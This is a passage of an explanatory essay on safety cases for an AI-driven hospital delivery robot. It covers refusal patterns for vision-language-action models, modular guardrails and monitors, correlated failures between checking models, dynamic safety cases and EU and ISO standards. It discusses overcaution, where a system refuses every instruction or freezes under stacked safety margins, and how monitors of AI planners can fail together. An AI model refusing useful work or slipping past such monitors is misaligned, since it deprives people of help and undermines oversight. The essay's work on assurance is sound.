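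The oxygen hose on the floor of room 7 isn't in the table. The safety case therefore needs a further claim that the list of hazards is complete enough, supported only by judgement based on staff workshops, incident reports and the porter's observations. I think this claim is the weakest part of any safety case for an open-ended robot.

### The SimLingo patterns

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* that existing methods lack reusable safety arguments for the hazards that verbal instructions create, such as a passenger telling a car to reverse while someone is standing behind it. They wrote part of a safety case for SimLingo, a VLA that drives a simulated car and follows such instructions.

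Yu and colleagues began with hazard analysis and risk assessment, a standard procedure in the car industry. Analysts list what the system should do and how each function could fail. They work out what each failure would cause in particular situations, and rate how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. Their study used nine situations, including overtaking, reversing and being at an intersection.

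The usual procedure covers only hazards, so they added "safe events", the expected results of following a harmless instruction. Without safe events, a car could satisfy the safety argument by refusing every instruction.

The result is two patterns, argument templates with blanks for a given system's details. One supports the claim that the system rejects dangerous instructions in each situation, and the other supports the claim that it accepts safe ones. For our robot, the first would cover "put the tray on her lap" and the second would cover "put the tray on the bedside table".

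The main claim about SimLingo, that it is sufficiently safe to use, is stated only for driving in the CARLA simulator, with a camera as the only sensor and with other vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. It therefore doesn't support any conclusion about real roads. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous instructions, inconsistent perception and the handling of uncertainty to future work, although these are some of the main reasons to worry about a generative model.

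The patterns organise an argument, but the claims at the bottom of the argument tree still need strong evidence. The procedure is to look for that evidence in the system's existing documents, which makes it tempting to attach whatever is already there. An argument by situation also works only if it covers every situation the car will meet, including combinations. For example, a car can be slowing down, changing lanes and approaching an intersection at once.

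It is also hard to label an instruction safe or dangerous, because the label depends on the scene. In Lin and colleagues' test, adding one everyday object to a photograph reversed a planner's refusal in 5.7% of attempts. A hospital that tested refusals only in tidy rooms would have weak evidence for the "reject" branch.

### Safety in the model or around it

The "reject" branch relies on the model's own judgement, and people disagree about how much a safety case should depend on that. Some think developers should train safety into the model. Kim and colleagues argue against relying on this, but they describe the case for it fairly. Training on human feedback already shifts models substantially towards what users intend. "Constitutional" methods train models on written principles, and some researchers want safety to be an objective from the earliest stage of training.

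A well-trained model, like a human porter, might respond sensibly to a hazard that nobody listed. It can also choose a safe movement from the start, so a filter rarely has to push the arm into unfamiliar positions.

Developers don't necessarily hold a strict version of this view. When Google DeepMind announced its first Gemini Robotics models in March 2025, it described both training them to judge whether an action is safe in context and connecting them to separate low-level safety controllers for each type of robot.

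Kim and colleagues object that the pure form has no check between a wrong decision and the motors. A well-trained model can still misjudge an unfamiliar scene, and the robot will then carry out the mistake. They propose "modular safety guardrails", which consist of a monitoring layer and two gates. The monitoring layer assesses what the robot perceives, plans and is about to do. A decision gate can reject a plan or prompt the user to clarify, and an action gate can alter or block the motor commands. Every command has to pass through the gates.

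They want the guardrail to share no weights or training objective with the model it checks, and as little training data as possible. They also want each part to have a separate function, so that engineers can test or replace it without retraining the rest.

Their title calls such guardrails "necessary", but they support this with an argument about hypothetical deployments, not an experiment. They make a good case that any single protection leaves some hazards uncovered. For example, a motion filter can't recognise a dangerous handover, and a language model that reviews plans can't guarantee that the arm stays clear of people. This supports using several protections, but it is weaker support for this particular arrangement. The decision gate may itself need a large model to recognise a hazard, so it may fail in some of the same ways as the planner.

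The two views are compatible in practice. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous plan in one of every 10 deliveries, and a separate gate misses 1% of dangerous plans. One delivery in 1,000 then goes ahead with a dangerous plan. If better training cuts the proposals to one in 1,000 deliveries and the gate still misses 1% of them, the figure falls to one in 100,000. However, the gate may miss a larger share after the training, because the dangerous plans that remain may also be the hardest to recognise.

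### When cautious layers add up

Adding protections can also stop a robot from doing anything useful. Suppose a corridor is 2.4 m wide, a robot is 0.6 m wide, and a person standing against one wall takes up 0.5 m. That leaves 1.3 m, enough for the robot to pass with the required half-metre of clearance. But if the perception software enlarges the person's outline by 0.5 m, the planner adds another 0.5 m, and the motion filter adds its own 0.5 m, the robot needs 1.5 m and can't pass. It waits for the person to move, and if the person is waiting for it to pass, neither moves. Each allowance is reasonable on its own, but all three cover much the same uncertainty.

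Kim and colleagues call this stacked conservatism. In their example, a household robot is carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children rejects the plan, and the robot freezes, holding the pan where the child can still walk into it.

They suggest that the components share the work instead. The monitoring layer represents the danger as a region around the child that the robot must keep out of, with a radius of 1.0 m for a hot object instead of 0.3 m for an ordinary one. The decision gate lets the robot continue as long as the action gate can keep it outside that region. The robot slows down and puts the pan on a part of the counter farther from the child. If the action gate can't maintain the distance, the decision gate rejects the plan or asks a person for help.

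The example and its distances are hypothetical. A metre is not much if the child is running, so the region would have to grow with the child's speed, as in the calculation for visitors in the corridor. Still, the component that can measure a danger most precisely should apply the safety margin, and the others shouldn't add it again.

Review time causes a similar problem. A large model may take a while to review a plan, and a robot that stops for every review would be idle for much of the day. Kim and colleagues propose that the action gate apply cautious limits, such as slowing the arm, until the decision gate has finished.

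### Checks that fail together

Suppose one check misses 10% of dangerous failures and a second misses 20%. If their misses are independent, both miss

0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

or 2% of failures. But if every failure that gets past the better check also gets past the other, they miss 10% together, and the second check has added nothing. Without knowing how the misses overlap, the hospital can conclude only that the joint rate is somewhere between 0% and 10%.

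The checks don't need any direct connection for their misses to overlap. Imagine that 10% of failures happen in dim light, where the first check misses 55% and the second 65%. In good light, they miss 5% and 15%. Their averages are still 10% and 20%, but even if they fail independently within each kind of light, together they miss

0.1 × 0.55 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.15 ≈ 0.043

or 4.3% of failures, more than twice the figure for full independence. The dim scenes, only a tenth of the total, account for most of those joint misses.

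Overlapping failures are particularly likely when one foundation model checks another. Kim and colleagues point out that models from different companies can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods, and they call for measuring how far such models fail together. Buying the planner from one company and the reviewer from another may therefore provide less protection than it seems to.

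The hospital could measure how often both checks miss the same failure by running them on recorded failures. By the 3/n rule, it would need 150 failures without a joint miss to support a joint miss rate below 2%. If the robot fails in 1% of deliveries, collecting 150 failures takes about 15,000 deliveries. Staging failures in simulation is quicker, but the engineers who choose the scenes may leave out those that fool both checks.

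Changing what a check depends on is often easier, as when a laser scanner backs up a camera. For the fasting patient, the hospital could send the doctor's order straight to the robot's exclusion list, without waiting for somebody to update the diet record. The wristband check and the list would then no longer depend on the same clerk.

A second check also adds false alarms. If each check wrongly stops 5% of good deliveries, and those errors are independent, the two together wrongly stop nearly 10%. The second check may therefore help much less than expected, while the nurses still have to deal with its false alarms.

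### Reopening the argument

*Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* observes that a safety case written before the robot starts work depends on predictions. For example, the hospital predicts that nobody on the ward will approach the robot faster than 1.6 m/s. A dynamic safety case links these predictions to measurements from the working robot, so that people can reconsider the safety argument when a prediction proves wrong. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli described the idea in 2015 in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, using an example from aviation.

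In UL 4600, each measurement is a safety performance indicator that has a threshold and is attached to a particular claim. Leading indicators, such as the number of people who walked faster than the limit, give early warning. Lagging indicators, such as the number of burns, count harm that has already happened. A hospital needs both, but it would much rather reopen the safety argument because of a leading indicator than a lagging one.

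Herd and Heinemann turn these indicators into a running measure of confidence. In a window of observations, r meet the threshold and s break it, and the software calculates

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

Ten good observations give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. With eight good and two bad, belief is 0.67 and disbelief is 0.17. The software combines each window of observations with the earlier opinion of the claim, then moves some belief to disbelief in proportion to the violations. Confidence therefore falls immediately after a violation and recovers slowly.

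They tested this on a network that finds traffic cones around simulated roadworks. Before the drive, the network had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, which gave a belief of about 0.96 before they added uncertainty about the quality of the data. During the drive, a frame counted as a violation if the network missed at least half of the nearby cones. When it missed several, probably because some cones hid others, confidence in the claim fell and then slowly rose again. After a short night-time drive, there was still too little evidence for a firm conclusion.

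A hospital couldn't use this method directly, because the simulator supplied the true position of every cone, whereas a robot that misses a patient's hand has no separate record that the hand was there. The method also assumes that the windows are independent, although consecutive frames show much the same scene. Because the update deliberately departs from the ordinary rules of probability, a belief of 0.83 doesn't mean that the claim has an 83% chance of being true. *CUBICS* (2026) identifies a related gap in that most runtime monitors detect whether a limit has been broken, but don't estimate how likely a failure has become.

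The other part of the problem is working out which claims a change affects. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose a system for this and illustrate it with a robot that inspects a nuclear store. Each claim is labelled with the assumption to monitor and the effort needed to collect its evidence again. If a monitor detects a broken assumption, or confidence falls below a limit such as 0.95, the software marks the claim as reopened. After a system update, it sorts the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers then decide which need a new proof, a simulation or a manual review.

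Only the part that works before deployment has been built so far. When someone changes a formal requirement, the software reruns the PRISM model checker and rewrites the corresponding part of the argument. People still add the labels by hand, and learned components are left for future work.

The same sorting for our robot might look like this:

| Evidence | After a model update | After a move to another ward |
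|---|---|---|
| Braking distance | Still holds | Measure again if the floor differs |
| Limit on walking speed | Still holds | Measure again |
| Wristband check | Still holds | Confirm that the ward keeps the same records |
| Rules for plans | Still hold | Update the map and review the rules |
| Threshold for asking a nurse | Recalibrate if the planner changed | Recalibrate |
| Monitor that reads the VLA's activations | Retrain and recalibrate if the VLA changed | Recalibrate |
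| 300 deliveries without a failure | Start again | Start again |

A model update mostly means rechecking the claims about the generative models, while a move means rechecking nearly everything that describes the surroundings. The hospital can use the table only if it knows that an update has happened. If the model runs on a developer's servers, the hospital should insist on a fixed version, or at least on notice before each change.

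*Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025) reports few real applications of dynamic safety cases. It studies robot arms that share a workspace with people, an easier case because existing standards already limit the arms' force and speed, and a robot can measure both as it works. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which covers AI systems more generally, lists three obstacles to using dynamic safety cases at scale: the difficulty of handling so much incoming evidence, the difficulty of updating arguments automatically, and the lack of shared standards for doing either.

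Too many alerts would also make the review useless. Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a fall in confidence persists. That is sensible for decisions such as retraining a model, but when the tray is drifting towards a patient's hand, the robot has to stop immediately, and people can review the safety case afterwards.

### Standards and law in December 2026

A good safety case doesn't by itself make a robot legal to sell or use. Standards are mostly voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, but they strongly influence what evidence buyers and inspectors expect.

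**ISO 10218:2025** is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation around it. The standard excludes healthcare and service robots in places open to the public, so it doesn't cover our meal robot. Its requirements for stopping and for work near people are still a useful reference, but ISO 13482, on personal care robots, is a closer fit.

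ISO 25785-1 covers industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, such as walking humanoids. It is still a draft, so makers of these robots don't yet have a finished standard of their own to meet.

**ISO/IEC TS 22440** concerns AI in functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with functions that must work for a machine to be safe, such as an emergency stop. ISO and IEC published a report on the subject, TR 5469, in 2024 and have been developing the technical specification to provide more definite requirements. The specification matters most when a learned model performs a robot's safety function, for example by detecting people and triggering the stop.

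The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027; until then, the older Machinery Directive remains in force. The new regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, as well as such systems built into a machine. A VLA that only moves the tray, with a conventional scanner and brake to protect people, probably falls outside this category, but a learned detector that decides when to brake may fall inside it. It is debatable whether a network with fixed weights is "self-evolving". The rule gives manufacturers a reason to keep safety functions conventional and separate.

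The Regulation also requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to stay within their defined task and movement space, which is close to a legal requirement for an operational design domain.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments to the **EU AI Act** took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. These dates don't determine which duties apply to a robot, so its maker also has to check how the amended Act and the Machinery Regulation divide responsibility.

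Under the Machinery Regulation, someone who substantially modifies a machine after it is sold, whether physically or digitally, can take on the manufacturer's obligations. If the hospital retrains the VLA on its own deliveries in a way the manufacturer did not foresee, and this creates a hazard that needs new protective measures, the hospital may take on those obligations.
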